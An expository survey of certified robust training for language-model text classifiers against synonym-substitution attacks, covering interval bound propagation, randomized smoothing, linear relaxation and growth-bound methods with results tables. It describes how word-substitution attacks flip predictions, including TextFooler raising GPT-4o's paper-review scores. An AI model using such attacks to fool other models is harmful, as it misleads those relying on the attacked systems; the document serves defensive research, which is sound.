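# Certified robust training for neural language models in discrete and continuous space

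## Word substitution attacks and what a certificate proves

Certified robust training trains a neural network so that one can later prove, for a particular input, that no change within a given class alters the prediction. The idea comes from image classification, where the changes are small shifts in pixel values. For language models, the changes are mostly replacements of words with synonyms. Two research groups published the first proofs for word substitutions in 2019. One of the papers, *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019), also shows why such proofs are useful. An ordinary classifier correctly labelled a film review containing the words "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but labelled it positive when "found" was changed to "discovered".

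In a word substitution attack, the attacker replaces any number of words with allowed synonyms to change the model's prediction. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni et al., 2022) sorts attacks on text by whether they alter characters, words or whole sentences. Spell-checkers catch many character-level attacks, and paraphrased sentences often drift from the original meaning. Synonyms mostly preserve grammar and meaning, so a human reader is unlikely to notice the change.

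Larger models are still vulnerable to word substitution attacks. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that needs only the model's final answer and few queries. It outperformed earlier attacks on six language models, including BERT, LLaMA 2 and GPT-4o. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) describes attacks on language models that score research papers. TextFooler, an older algorithm that replaces the most influential words first, succeeded in up to 95% of attempts to raise GPT-4o's scores.

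The common defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate attacked texts and add them to the training data. This helps against the attacks they thought of, whereas a certificate covers every attack within stated rules, including those nobody has written yet.

### One review through a classifier

*UniT* (Ye, Yin and colleagues, 2023) divides a text classifier into three parts, and the training methods differ in which part they perturb. An example input is the review "This movie was great".

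The first part, the embedding module, looks up a vector, or embedding, for each word (strictly, for each token, the word or word fragment that the model treats as a unit). In the standard version of BERT each embedding has 768 numbers, so four words become a table of 4 × 768 numbers. The second part, the feature extractor, combines the rows of this table. In BERT it is a stack of transformer layers, which let each position use information from the others. The third part, the final classifier, is one layer that takes from the extractor a single vector of 768 numbers representing the whole review and turns it into scores for "positive" and "negative". The label with the higher score is the prediction.

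Replacing "great" with "good" moves one row of the table to a different point, which changes the review's vector and both scores. The attack works if the change reverses the order of the scores. The attacker can only replace one word with another, because most points between the two embeddings correspond to no word. In this sense, the set of texts is a discrete input space. Embeddings and hidden features are in a continuous space, where a point can move by any small amount, and much of the mathematics of certification relies on this continuity.

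Four public datasets recur in the experiments:

- IMDB holds long film reviews with positive or negative labels, 25,000 for training and 25,000 for testing.
- SST2 also consists of film reviews with two labels, 67,349 for training and 1,821 for testing.
- Yelp has 444,101 restaurant reviews for training and 126,670 for testing, again positive or negative.
- AG News has 120,000 news texts for training and 7,600 for testing, in four classes: world, sports, business, and science and technology.

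### Counting what an attacker can reach

For each word wᵢ of a text X = [w₁, …, wₙ], the synonym set S(wᵢ) lists the words that an attacker may put in its place, including wᵢ itself. The attacker chooses separately at every position, so the set of reachable texts is

A(X) = { [w′₁, …, w′ₙ] : w′ᵢ ∈ S(wᵢ) for every i }

and its size is the product m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ, where mᵢ is the number of words in S(wᵢ). Suppose "movie" has the set {movie, film, picture}, "great" has {great, good, fine, terrific}, and the other two words have only themselves. The attacker can then reach 1 × 3 × 1 × 4 = 12 texts. Anyone can run all twelve through the model, and if the prediction never changes, that is already a proof.

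Real reviews have too many possible substitutions to check every resulting text. Jia and colleagues allow each word at most eight substitutes, which makes nine choices including the original word, so 33 words with nine choices each produce more than 10³¹ texts. This is about the median they report for an IMDB review, and the maximum is 10²⁷¹. At a billion texts per second, classifying every version of the median review would take more than 300 trillion years.

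Giving all synonyms the same embedding would prevent synonym swaps from affecting a model's output, but it would also give some words with opposite meanings the same embedding. Any two words connected by a chain of synonyms would have to share one. Jia and colleagues found that, in a vocabulary of 50,000 words, this put 19,122 in a single group that contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

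Papers use different rules to build their synonym sets. Jia and colleagues take a word's nearest neighbours, within a distance limit, in a vector space adjusted to push antonyms apart. At test time they also drop substitutes to which a language model assigns too low a probability in context. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) accepts any word whose vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the original's, a measure of how closely the two vectors point the same way. These choices can matter as much as the training method. Ye, Gong and Liu certified 87.35% of their IMDB test reviews with BERT. When Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022) reran the method with the larger substitution table of Jia and colleagues, in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, the figure was 69.20%. The two runs may also differ in other ways, but a certified percentage is hard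 to interpret without its synonym table.

The substitutes are not always synonyms. Ye, Yin and colleagues give an example of an altered IMDB review in which "last night" has become "last nuit" and "our emotions" has become "unser emotions". Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, illustrate the weakness of large language models with a review that calls an airline's response to delayed flights "thoughtful". Changing the word to "polite", which is arguably fainter praise, can flip the model's judgement from positive. The formal guarantee covers every substitute on the list, sensible or not, and no others. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add that many certified defences assume the defender knows the attacker's list, which is often unrealistic.

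### What a certificate proves

A certificate for a text X is a proof that the model's prediction f(X) equals f(X′) for every X′ in A(X). Each text needs its own proof. A certificate doesn't show that the prediction is correct, since a model can give all 10³¹ versions of a review the same wrong label. Researchers therefore count a certificate only when the prediction is correct.

*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a systematic review of the field, treats proving this without enumeration as a search for the worst case. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. If the smallest margin over all allowed inputs is above zero for every rival, the prediction cannot change. Finding that smallest margin exactly is NP-complete, and no fast general algorithm is known for such problems. Practical methods instead compute a pessimistic estimate that is guaranteed not to exceed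 the true minimum. If the estimate is positive for every rival, the proof succeeds. If it is negative, an attack may exist or the estimate may be too crude, so a missing certificate is not evidence that the model is vulnerable on that text.

This leads to the relation between the main measures of accuracy. The quantity of interest is true robust accuracy, the share of test texts that the model classifies correctly in every reachable version. Nobody can measure it directly on long reviews, but two measurable quantities enclose it:

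certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the model classifies correctly and that receive a certificate. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy because some robust texts do not receive one. Accuracy under attack is the share of test texts that the model still classifies correctly after a particular attack algorithm has been run. It is an upper bound because the algorithm tries only a tiny part of A(X) and can miss a combination of substitutions that would cause an error.

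The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is sometimes small. Jia and colleagues trained a convolutional network, a small model that processes text through a sliding window, and tested it on 1,000 IMDB reviews. It had 74.2% certified accuracy and 75.0% accuracy under a genetic attack, which selects and recombines altered texts over many rounds. Its true robust accuracy on those reviews must lie between these two figures, which are only 0.8 points apart. When they trained the same kind of network on data with random synonym replacements mixed in, the figures were 0.3% and 35.2%, a range too wide for the certificate to be useful.

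Accuracy under attack can also fall as attacks improve. Ye, Gong and Liu measured ordinary BERT on IMDB at 91% clean accuracy (the share of unattacked test texts classified correctly) and 20.1% under TextFooler. Zhao and colleagues, using a different attack and synonym table, reduced BERT's accuracy to 5.68%. Ye, Gong and Liu certified 87.35% accuracy for their protected version of BERT, which means that no attack limited to their synonym sets can push accuracy on the same test reviews below that figure, apart from a small statistical error from their method of proof.

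Certified accuracy is a product of two factors:

certified accuracy = clean accuracy × certification ratio

The certification ratio is the share of correctly classified texts that also receive a certificate. Ye, Yin and colleagues trained a classifier on Yelp with the method of Zhao and colleagues and found a clean accuracy of 93.88% and a certification ratio of 94.38%. Multiplying the two gives 88.60%, the share of all reviews that are both correctly classified and certified. Out of 10,000 reviews, the model would classify 9,388 correctly, and 8,860 of those would be certified. Reporting the two rates separately is useful because it distinguishes the 612 reviews the model would misclassify from the 528 it would classify correctly but without a proof.

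### Bounds or votes

There are two ways to obtain the proof. A deterministic method works on the base model, the trained network that gives one prediction for one input. It starts from a region that contains every embedding the attacker could produce and computes limits on the network's output scores. Suppose the limits are 1.2 to 2.0 for "positive" and −0.5 to 0.9 for "negative". No substitution can change the prediction, because the lowest possible "positive" score is higher than the highest possible "negative" score. If the upper limit for "negative" were 1.4, the ranges would overlap and the method would prove nothing. Interval bound propagation (IBP), the technique of Jia and colleagues, computes these limits layer by layer. The result doesn't depend on chance, but the method requires access to the network's weights, and the limits tend to widen at every layer. Zhao and colleagues tried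 IBP on BERT and could not report any certified accuracy because the limits were too loose to use.

Randomized smoothing avoids the network's interior. It wraps the base model in a second classifier, the smoothed model, which perturbs the input at random many times, asks the base model for a prediction each time, and returns the most frequent answer. The proof rests on overlap. Two texts that differ by a few synonyms produce similar collections of random perturbations, so the vote shares for the two texts cannot differ much, whatever the base model does with any single input. Let q be the most that any allowed substitution can move the vote share of any class. If the leading class has share p₁ and the runner-up p₂, the attacker can at worst bring them to p₁ − q and p₂ + q, and the leader stays ahead whenever

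p₁ − p₂ > 2q.

If the leading class has a share of 0.90, the runner-up has 0.10, and q = 0.30, the worst case is 0.60 against 0.40, so the certificate holds. At q = 0.45, the worst case is 0.45 against 0.55, so it fails. For methods that add noise to vectors, the equivalent certificate is a distance within which the winning class cannot change.

Smoothing treats the base model as a black box, which is why Wang and colleagues favour it for large language models, whose size and inaccessible internals rule out most other methods. The true vote shares are unknown, so one has to estimate them from samples and then prove the result for the lowest share that is still plausible. If 100 random perturbations all get the same answer, one can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that the true share is at least 93.3%. With 30,000 perturbations in agreement, that bound rises to 99.98%. Zhao and colleagues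 draw 30,000 samples per text for certification at 99.9% confidence, and Ye, Gong and Liu draw 5,000 at 99%.

So the certificate holds only with a stated probability. A deterministic method never certifies a text that an attack can break, while a probabilistic one does so with at most a small probability α. At α = 0.001, a test set the size of Yelp's would contain at most 127 false certificates on average, and that many only if every review were breakable. This defect is small. A more practical limitation is that the guarantee covers only the smoothed model, so anyone who deploys the base model alone for speed has no certificate.

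### Where training introduces the perturbation

Neither kind of proof works well on an ordinary network, because the bounds are too loose or the votes too divided. The model has to be trained with perturbations, which can be applied to words, embeddings or hidden features. SAFER, the method of Ye, Gong and Liu, replaces words at random from a perturbation set that may be larger than the synonym set. Other methods perturb the embeddings, using either a region around each word's vector or random noise. CISS, the method of Zhao and colleagues, adds noise to hidden features.

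"Discrete or continuous" describes where the perturbation acts, while "deterministic or probabilistic" describes the kind of proof a method produces. The two distinctions are easy to confuse because both separate IBP from SAFER.

| Method | What training perturbs | Space | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | regions around word embeddings | continuous | deterministic |
| SAFER | words, by random replacement | discrete | probabilistic |
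| CISS | hidden features, by Gaussian noise | continuous | probabilistic |
| UniT, word version | words, passed on as their embeddings | discrete | probabilistic |
| UniT, noise version | word embeddings, by Gaussian noise | continuous | probabilistic |

CISS is the clearest example of why the two should be kept separate. It uses interval bounds to work out how far synonyms can move a text's hidden features, and random votes to show that the prediction stays the same under a move of that size. The interval bounds are deterministic, but the certificate as a whole is only as certain as the vote. No method in the table is both discrete and deterministic. Checking all twelve versions of "This movie was great" would be both, but checking every version becomes impossible once a text is longer than a few dozen words.

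## Training on interval bounds around synonym embeddings

Interval bound propagation needs a lower and an upper limit for every input number. For images, these limits come directly from the range of small pixel changes, but synonyms are separate points in embedding space. Jia and colleagues therefore draw a box around these points and train the network to keep the box from widening as it passes through the layers.

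### From synonyms to a box

For each position in the text, the method takes the embeddings of all words in the synonym set and records the smallest and largest value in every coordinate. If φ(w)ⱼ is the j-th number in the embedding of word w, the limits at position i are

ℓᵢⱼ = min φ(w)ⱼ and uᵢⱼ = max φ(w)ⱼ, over all w in S(wᵢ).

These limits describe the smallest axis-aligned box (one with sides parallel to the coordinate axes) that contains the synonym embeddings. Every text in A(X) lies inside the box, so a proof for the whole box covers every text. The proof must also hold at points in the box that match no word, and it can fail at those points.

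Suppose a word has one synonym, the two embeddings are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the model's score is the sum of the coordinates. Both words score 1, so swapping them doesn't change the score. The interval box around them runs from 0 to 1 in each coordinate, so it includes the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1), which score 0 and 2. If the model predicts "positive" for any score above 0.5, the range of 0 to 2 is too wide to certify the prediction, even though no attack exists. The convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains both points, is the line segment between them. Every point on it has the form (t, 1 − t) and therefore scores exactly 1.

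Boxes are popular anyway because they are cheap. A box needs two numbers per coordinate at every layer, whereas a hull becomes a more complicated shape after the first nonlinear step. Jia and colleagues keep the box and move the words. They start from fixed pre-trained word vectors φ_pre(w) and pass each one through a small learned layer before drawing the box:

φ(w) = ReLU(g(φ_pre(w)))

Here g is a linear map and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the toy example, g could compute the sum and difference of the coordinates. It would send the two words to (1, 1) and (1, −1), and ReLU would change the second to (1, 0). The new box has no width in its first coordinate, which is the score, so the interval method now also gives exactly 1.

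The order of the two steps matters. Drawing the box around the original vectors and then passing it through the same layer gives a range of 0 to 2 for the sum, as before. Jia and colleagues tried this order and also tried omitting the layer. In both cases, the convolutional networks they trained reached at most 52.2% certified accuracy on their IMDB development set, about 20 points below the full method. With the layer in place, robust training made the box narrower than it was around the original vectors for 78.2% of the words that have synonyms, compared with 54.5% after ordinary training.

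### From the box to a training loss

The next step is to compute limits for each layer from the limits of the layer before. For a linear layer with output z = a·x + b, the method finds the midpoint μ and the radius r of the new interval:

μ = a·(ℓ + u)/2 + b and r = |a|·(u − ℓ)/2, so that μ − r ≤ z ≤ μ + r.

If z = 2x₁ − x₂, with x₁ between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 3, then the interval for z has midpoint −0.5 and radius 2.5, so z lies between −3 and 2. Applying a function that never decreases to both ends gives the bounds on its output, which for ReLU are 0 and 2.

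Those two rules cover a convolutional network. Other language models also multiply two numbers that both depend on the input, and they use softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. Jia and colleagues derived rules for both. The extremes of a product always occur at the ends of the two intervals, so one computes four products and keeps the smallest and the largest. A softmax weight is highest when its own score is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible:

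upper limit for item c = exp(u_c) / (exp(u_c) + Σ exp(ℓⱼ)), summed over all j ≠ c.

The lower limit swaps the roles of u and ℓ.

At the end of the network, the worst case puts the correct class at its lower limit and every rival at its upper limit. In the earlier example of a positive review, that means 1.2 for "positive" against 0.9 for "negative", and the usual cross-entropy loss is 0.554. No text within the attacker's reach can produce a higher loss. Training minimises a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and this upper bound:

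(1 − κ) · loss + κ · bound

If the unattacked review scores 1.6 against 0.2, its ordinary loss is 0.220. With κ = 0.8, the value used for the IMDB models, the objective is 0.2 × 0.220 + 0.8 × 0.554 = 0.49. Training can lower this objective by improving classification or by finding weights that keep the intervals narrow, and κ sets the balance between the two.

Starting with the full box makes training harder. Jia and colleagues shrink it towards the original word by a factor ε:

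ℓ(ε) = φ(wᵢ) − ε(φ(wᵢ) − ℓ) and u(ε) = φ(wᵢ) + ε(u − φ(wᵢ)).

At ε = 0 the box is a single point and the bound equals the ordinary loss. For the convolutional network, ε rises steadily to 1 over the first 40 passes through the training data, and κ rises with it. Using the full box from the start cut certified accuracy on development reviews from 72.5% to 67.6%. For an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word while keeping a running summary, certified accuracy fell from 62.5% to 43.7%. Raising κ gradually was unnecessary, and the convolutional network did slightly better with κ fixed.

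### Results on IMDB and SNLI

Jia and colleagues tested on IMDB and SNLI. SNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The attacker could change only the second sentence. On IMDB, the researchers deleted every word outside the 50,000-word vocabulary from which the synonyms came. The attacker cannot replace words that have no synonyms, so a model could otherwise have been certified as robust by relying on them.

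They compared training on the bound with standard training and with data augmentation, which added four copies of each training text with words randomly substituted. All figures are percentages of test texts.

| Model | Training | Accuracy under genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | standard | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| IMDB, convolutional | data augmentation | 35.2 | 0.3 |
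| IMDB, convolutional | interval bound | 75.0 | 74.2 |
| IMDB, LSTM | standard | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| IMDB, LSTM | data augmentation | 33.0 | 0.0 |
| IMDB, LSTM | interval bound | 64.7 | 63.0 |
| SNLI, attention-based | standard | 40.3 | 1.4 |
| SNLI, attention-based | data augmentation | 70.8 | 1.4 |
| SNLI, attention-based | interval bound | 73.7 | 72.4 |

On long film reviews, training on the interval bound roughly doubled accuracy under attack compared with data augmentation, but on SNLI the advantage was only three points. SNLI sentences are short, so randomly augmented copies cover much more of what an attacker can do, and the interval method mainly adds a proof of robustness.

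On IMDB, the genetic attack mostly fooled the robustly trained network on examples where its confidence was already low. Before the attack, the network had put more than 70% confidence in the correct class in only 14% of these cases, compared with 92% for the standard network. Errors that required changing more than a couple of words at once almost disappeared, as one would expect from a method that bounds all the changes together.

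Training on interval bounds lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 81% for the convolutional network on IMDB, and from 83% to 79% on SNLI for a simpler model that adds up word vectors. The robust IMDB network reached only 86% on its own training reviews, less than the standard network scored on reviews it had never seen, so overfitting doesn't explain the drop. Making the network deeper or wider didn't help, but Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might.

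### A region for a few substitutions

The box lets an attacker replace every word at once. Sometimes a smaller threat is more realistic, such as three typing errors in a sentence. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) limits the attacker to changing at most δ words or characters and replaces the box at the input with a tighter shape.

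For δ = 1, they take the vector x₀ of the original text and the vectors p₁, …, p_M of all texts with one substitution. The convex hull of these M + 1 points contains everything the attacker can reach. For larger δ the number of reachable texts explodes, so they keep the same corners and stretch them away from the original by a factor of δ:

zₘ = x₀ + δ(pₘ − x₀)

The stretched region, called a simplex, still contains every reachable text. A text with k substitutions has the vector x₀ + Σ(pₘ − x₀), with one term for each substitution, which equals (1 − k/δ)·x₀ + (1/δ)·Σzₘ. When k is at most δ, the weights on the corners x₀ and zₘ are non-negative and sum to one, so the vector lies in the corners' convex hull. In "This movie was great", with two alternatives for "movie" and three for "great", six corners enclose all twelve texts at δ = 2.

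The method bounds the first layer's outputs by evaluating the layer at each corner and taking the smallest and largest value of each output. These bounds are exact over the region because a linear function always has its extremes at corners. In the toy example with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), this gives a score of exactly 1 without any learned layer. From the second layer on, the method uses ordinary boxes. The stretching makes the simplex a poor fit for an attacker with an unlimited budget, since at large δ the corners lie far beyond any real synonym.

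Huang and colleagues trained small convolutional networks with a similar weighted loss. They limited the number of changes an attacker could make, so they could measure true robust accuracy by checking every reachable text, which is impossible on long reviews. On SST with up to three typing errors, one sentence could have as many as 1,436,026 versions. The adversarially trained network scored 74.9% under HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to choose its changes, but only 25.8% under the exhaustive check. The network trained on interval bounds scored 73.1% on both measures. Its clean accuracy was 74.2%, compared with 79.8% after standard training.

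With up to three synonym substitutions, the advantage of interval training was much smaller. True robust accuracy was 76.5% for interval training, 74.6% for adversarial training and 69.8% for standard training. Clean accuracy, in the same order, was 81.7%, 85.0% and 84.8%. Compared with adversarial training, interval training gives about two points more robust accuracy and a proof that takes two passes through the network, but about three points less accuracy on ordinary text.

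### Why the limits widen with depth

An interval contains no information about how two numbers vary together. Take two numbers x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and a layer that computes (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2. The layer only rotates and reflects the plane, and applying it twice returns the original numbers, so the true range after two layers is still −1 to 1. The interval rule multiplies the radius by √2 at each layer, which gives −2 to 2. After twenty layers the true range is still −1 to 1, but the computed range is 1,024 times as wide. With 768 numbers per position, as in BERT, a single layer of this kind can widen the interval by a factor of up to √768, about 28.

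Attention, the part of a Transformer that lets each position use information from the others, has the same problem in a worse form. It multiplies vectors called queries and keys to get scores, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and averages a third set of vectors using those weights. Suppose two positions have scores between 0 and 2, and both carry the value 1. Their weighted average is always 1. But the interval rule for softmax bounds each weight separately between 0.12 and 0.88, without requiring the two to sum to one, so the computed average ranges from 0.24 to 1.76.

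Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, measured how quickly this adds up. They took Transformers with one to three layers and ordinary training, and calculated how far the embedding of one word could move in any direction with the prediction still proved constant. They also searched the vocabulary for the nearest word that did change the prediction, which gives a ceiling. These are their averages on Yelp:

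| Layers | Interval bounds | Linear relaxation | Nearest word that changes the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

Each extra layer shrank the distance certified with intervals by a factor of several hundred or more, although the networks hardly differed in how easily a real word could fool them. BERT's standard version has twelve layers. Training on the bound can narrow the intervals of a small network that starts from random weights, but BERT starts from weights that were pre-trained without regard to intervals. This may be why Zhao and colleagues got no usable result from IBP on BERT.

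### Bringing synonyms closer together

A smaller box at the input means narrower limits at every later layer. Huang and colleagues saw the effect when they switched to word vectors that linguists' synonym and antonym lists had helped to adjust: even for a network with standard training, IBP could verify up to 33.2% more examples. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, train the embeddings for this purpose directly. Their method, EIBC, minimises the following quantity for each word w:

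‖max |φ(w) − φ(w′)|‖₁ − average of min(d(w, v), α) + α

The first term adds up the distance from w to its farthest synonym w′ in each coordinate, so reducing it shrinks the box. The average is over randomly chosen other words v, and d is the distance between v and w. This average rewards keeping unrelated words apart, up to a distance of α = 10. Without it, chains of synonyms would pull "good" and "terrible" together.

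On the same convolutional architecture, adding EIBC to interval training raised certified accuracy from 76.73% to 84.78% on IMDB, from 88.72% to 93.66% on Yelp and from 69.15% to 76.95% on SST2. The embeddings alone provided much of this accuracy, since a network with EIBC embeddings reached 72.37% on IMDB after a single pass of ordinary training, though further ordinary training lowered the figure. The combined method also beat the 75.25% that Zhao and colleagues certified with CISS on BERT, a far larger model.

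The same comparison lists the original convolutional network of Jia and colleagues at 67.83% on IMDB, well below the 74.2% in their own paper. A different synonym rule may explain the gap, since Wang, Yang and colleagues describe theirs without the language-model filter that removed implausible substitutions at test time. The eight-point gain is more reliable than either number alone, because it compares models with the same network type and substitutions.

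### Tighter bounds for LSTMs and Transformers

An LSTM's depth grows with the length of the text, because each word adds a step to the computation. *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) introduces a method called ARC. Many altered texts begin with the same words, so ARC stores the hidden states for a shared beginning and reuses them instead of recomputing them for every variant (*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models*, 2023). The user defines the allowed changes as small string programs, which can duplicate a word as well as replace it. Zhang and colleagues also train with ARC's bounds, and their models withstood combinations of changes better than models from earlier training methods.

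Linear relaxation works on the lost relationships between numbers. For each number in the network, it stores two linear functions of an earlier layer or the input, one below and one above, in place of two constants. In the rotation example the functions multiply out to exactly x₁ after two layers, and the range stays at −1 to 1. Error enters only at nonlinear steps. For a product xy with x between ℓₓ and uₓ and y between ℓᵧ and uᵧ, Shi and colleagues use the planes

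ℓᵧ·x + ℓₓ·y − ℓₓ·ℓᵧ ≤ xy ≤ uᵧ·x + ℓₓ·y − ℓₓ·uᵧ.

The left side follows from expanding (x − ℓₓ)(y − ℓᵧ) ≥ 0, and the right side from expanding (x − ℓₓ)(uᵧ − y) ≥ 0. The method treats softmax as a sequence of exponentials, a sum and a division, and bounds each step with planes or lines.

In their table, Shi and colleagues report that the distance they could prove for three-layer models was about 100 million times larger with linear bounds than with intervals. But it was only 7% of the ceiling, compared with 48% for one-layer models. They left out BERT because it was too hard to verify tightly. They also removed the variance term from layer normalisation, the step that rescales the numbers at each position, because that term loosens the bounds.

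Their attacker moves one or two embeddings within a ball rather than choosing from a synonym list. In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) presented software that derives linear bounds automatically for general network architectures and can handle synonym substitutions directly. A linear function of a text's embeddings is a sum with one term per position, so one can find its worst value over the listed synonyms exactly, without enclosing them in a box. Xu and colleagues do this by dynamic programming, which builds the answer from smaller parts of the problem. They also introduced loss fusion, a shortcut that greatly reduces the computation needed to train with the bounds.

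Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023) derived tighter bounds for softmax in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* and confirmed the benefit on a Transformer trained on SST2. DeepT, another verifier for Transformers, uses zonotopes, which are regions whose description includes how coordinates vary together.

### How large a Transformer can be in 2026

In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) certify Transformers with up to six layers, as well as TinyBERT, a compressed four-layer version of BERT. Their method, BuFFeT, adds a second pair of planes to the pair used by Shi and colleagues. If x and y both lie between 0 and 2, the original upper plane for xy is 2x. At x = 2 and y = 0, this plane gives 4, but the true product is 0. The plane 2y is also valid and gives 0 there, but it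 gives 4 at x = 0 and y = 2, where the true product is again 0. Any weighted average of two valid upper planes is also valid, so BuFFeT can choose a weight for every product in the network. One version picks the better plane by a simple rule, and another adjusts all the weights by gradient descent until the proof succeeds.

At six layers, the optimised version certified distances up to 3.6 times as large as the original planes did, and on TinyBERT up to about 2.7 times. It averaged 973 seconds per task on the six-layer SST model, compared with 11 for the original method. All 1,400 tasks involved one perturbed word within a ball around its embedding, and Liu and colleagues concede that such a ball may contain few meaningful words. The method verifies existing models and doesn't train them, so it is far from certifying a BERT-sized classifier against synonyms at every position.

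*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) uses the full-sized weights of GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer language model, but analyzes its attention heads one at a time. It finds that the main difficulty comes from the product of queries and keys, not from softmax. The exact worst-case output of a single head can be computed efficiently when the attacker chooses from a list of substitute tokens. If the embeddings instead vary within boxes, such as those drawn around synonyms, and the query varies too, the problem is NP-hard even with two tokens.

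Ataei also partly explains why linear relaxation gives loose bounds. Methods that bound one operation at a time add up the worst case for each, even though there may be no single input that produces them all. His bound, which treats the operations jointly, was typically four to twenty times tighter on GPT-2's attention heads. But it only limits what one head can contribute, and certifying a prediction would require combining these limits across 144 heads and the layers between them.

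## Training that limits how fast the output can change

Interval bounds must be recomputed for every text, because each text has its own boxes. An alternative is to set one limit, for all texts, on how fast the network's output can change as the embeddings move. Suppose the margin between two classes can change by at most 3 per unit of distance, and the allowed substitutions move the embeddings by at most 0.2. Then the margin changes by at most 0.6, so any prediction with a margin above 0.6 is certified.

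The number 3 in this example is a Lipschitz constant. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, defines it as the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. The constant is 1/4 for the sigmoid function, 1 for tanh and 1/2 for softmax. When one layer feeds the next, multiplying their constants gives an upper limit on the constant for the two together. Like other layer-by-layer bounds, this product usually overestimates the true value.

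### A separate limit for every coordinate

Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, replace the single constant with a table of limits, the growth bound matrix (GBM). Each entry Mᵢⱼ limits how fast output i can change with input coordinate j:

|∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ| ≤ Mᵢⱼ for every input x.

If a substitution shifts coordinate j by δⱼ, the mean value theorem gives

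|Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ·|δⱼ|.

For a network with one output, F = tanh(2x₁ + x₂), the per-coordinate bounds are M = (2, 1), because the slope of tanh is never above 1. If a synonym moves the embedding from (1, 0) to (0.9, −0.2), the output can change by at most 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.4. A single Lipschitz constant would have to be 2 to cover the first coordinate, so the bound for the total shift of 0.3 would be 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The actual change is only 0.042, because tanh is almost flat at this point, but M also has to hold in the steep region around zero.

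As with linear relaxation, one can find the worst synonym at each position separately and add up the results, so a position with nine choices requires only nine calculations.

The way to compute M depends on the network. In a convolutional network, Mᵢⱼ is the largest absolute weight that filter i can apply to coordinate j, since ReLU and tanh have slopes of at most 1 and max-pooling passes on the value from a single window. S4, a model that updates its state linearly as it reads a text, has constant derivatives that can be computed directly from its weight matrices. An LSTM's derivatives are harder to bound because its gates multiply one another, so Bouri and Saoud bound each factor with intervals and combine the bounds.

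Training then minimises

(1 − β) · cross-entropy loss + β · Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ.

On IMDB this reduced the sum of the entries from 10,475 to 4,010 for a convolutional network and from 96.5 to 45.3 for a BiLSTM, an LSTM that reads the text in both directions. The penalty doesn't require a synonym list, although a certificate would. With the penalty, one pass through the IMDB training data took 25 seconds for the BiLSTM, compared with almost five minutes for interval training. The convolutional network's clean accuracy rose slightly, from 89.7% to 90.2%.

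However, these matrices don't cover the whole classifier. The convolutional model's matrix ends at the pooled features, so a certificate would also have to account for the final layer. The gap is more serious for the BiLSTM, where Bouri and Saoud compute M only for the last cell in each direction. A substitution earlier in the text reaches that cell through the stored states, and M doesn't limit how much those states have changed. In the experiments with BERT embeddings, BERT's twelve frozen layers are the embedding layer, so the matrix also leaves out how they respond to a synonym. The BERT-based model kept 90.6% accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB, compared with 84.4% for the next-best defence, but this result doesn't certify its robustness.

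### Adding a limit on curvature

A year later, Bouri and colleagues extended the method to second derivatives, which measure how quickly the slope itself changes. Their smooth growth bound tensor (S-GBT) is a table T with three indices:

|∂²Fᵢ/∂xⱼ∂xₖ| ≤ Tᵢⱼₖ for every input x.

The limit on the output now has a linear and a quadratic term:

|Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ·|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ·|δⱼ|·|δₖ|

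and the training loss penalises both tables:

cross-entropy loss + β · Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ + γ · Σᵢⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ.

In the example, the second derivative of tanh is at most 4/(3√3), about 0.77, so the four entries of T are 0.77 times 4, 2, 2 and 1. For the same synonym, the quadratic term is ½ × 0.77 × (0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.062. Adding this term raises the limit from 0.4 to 0.462.

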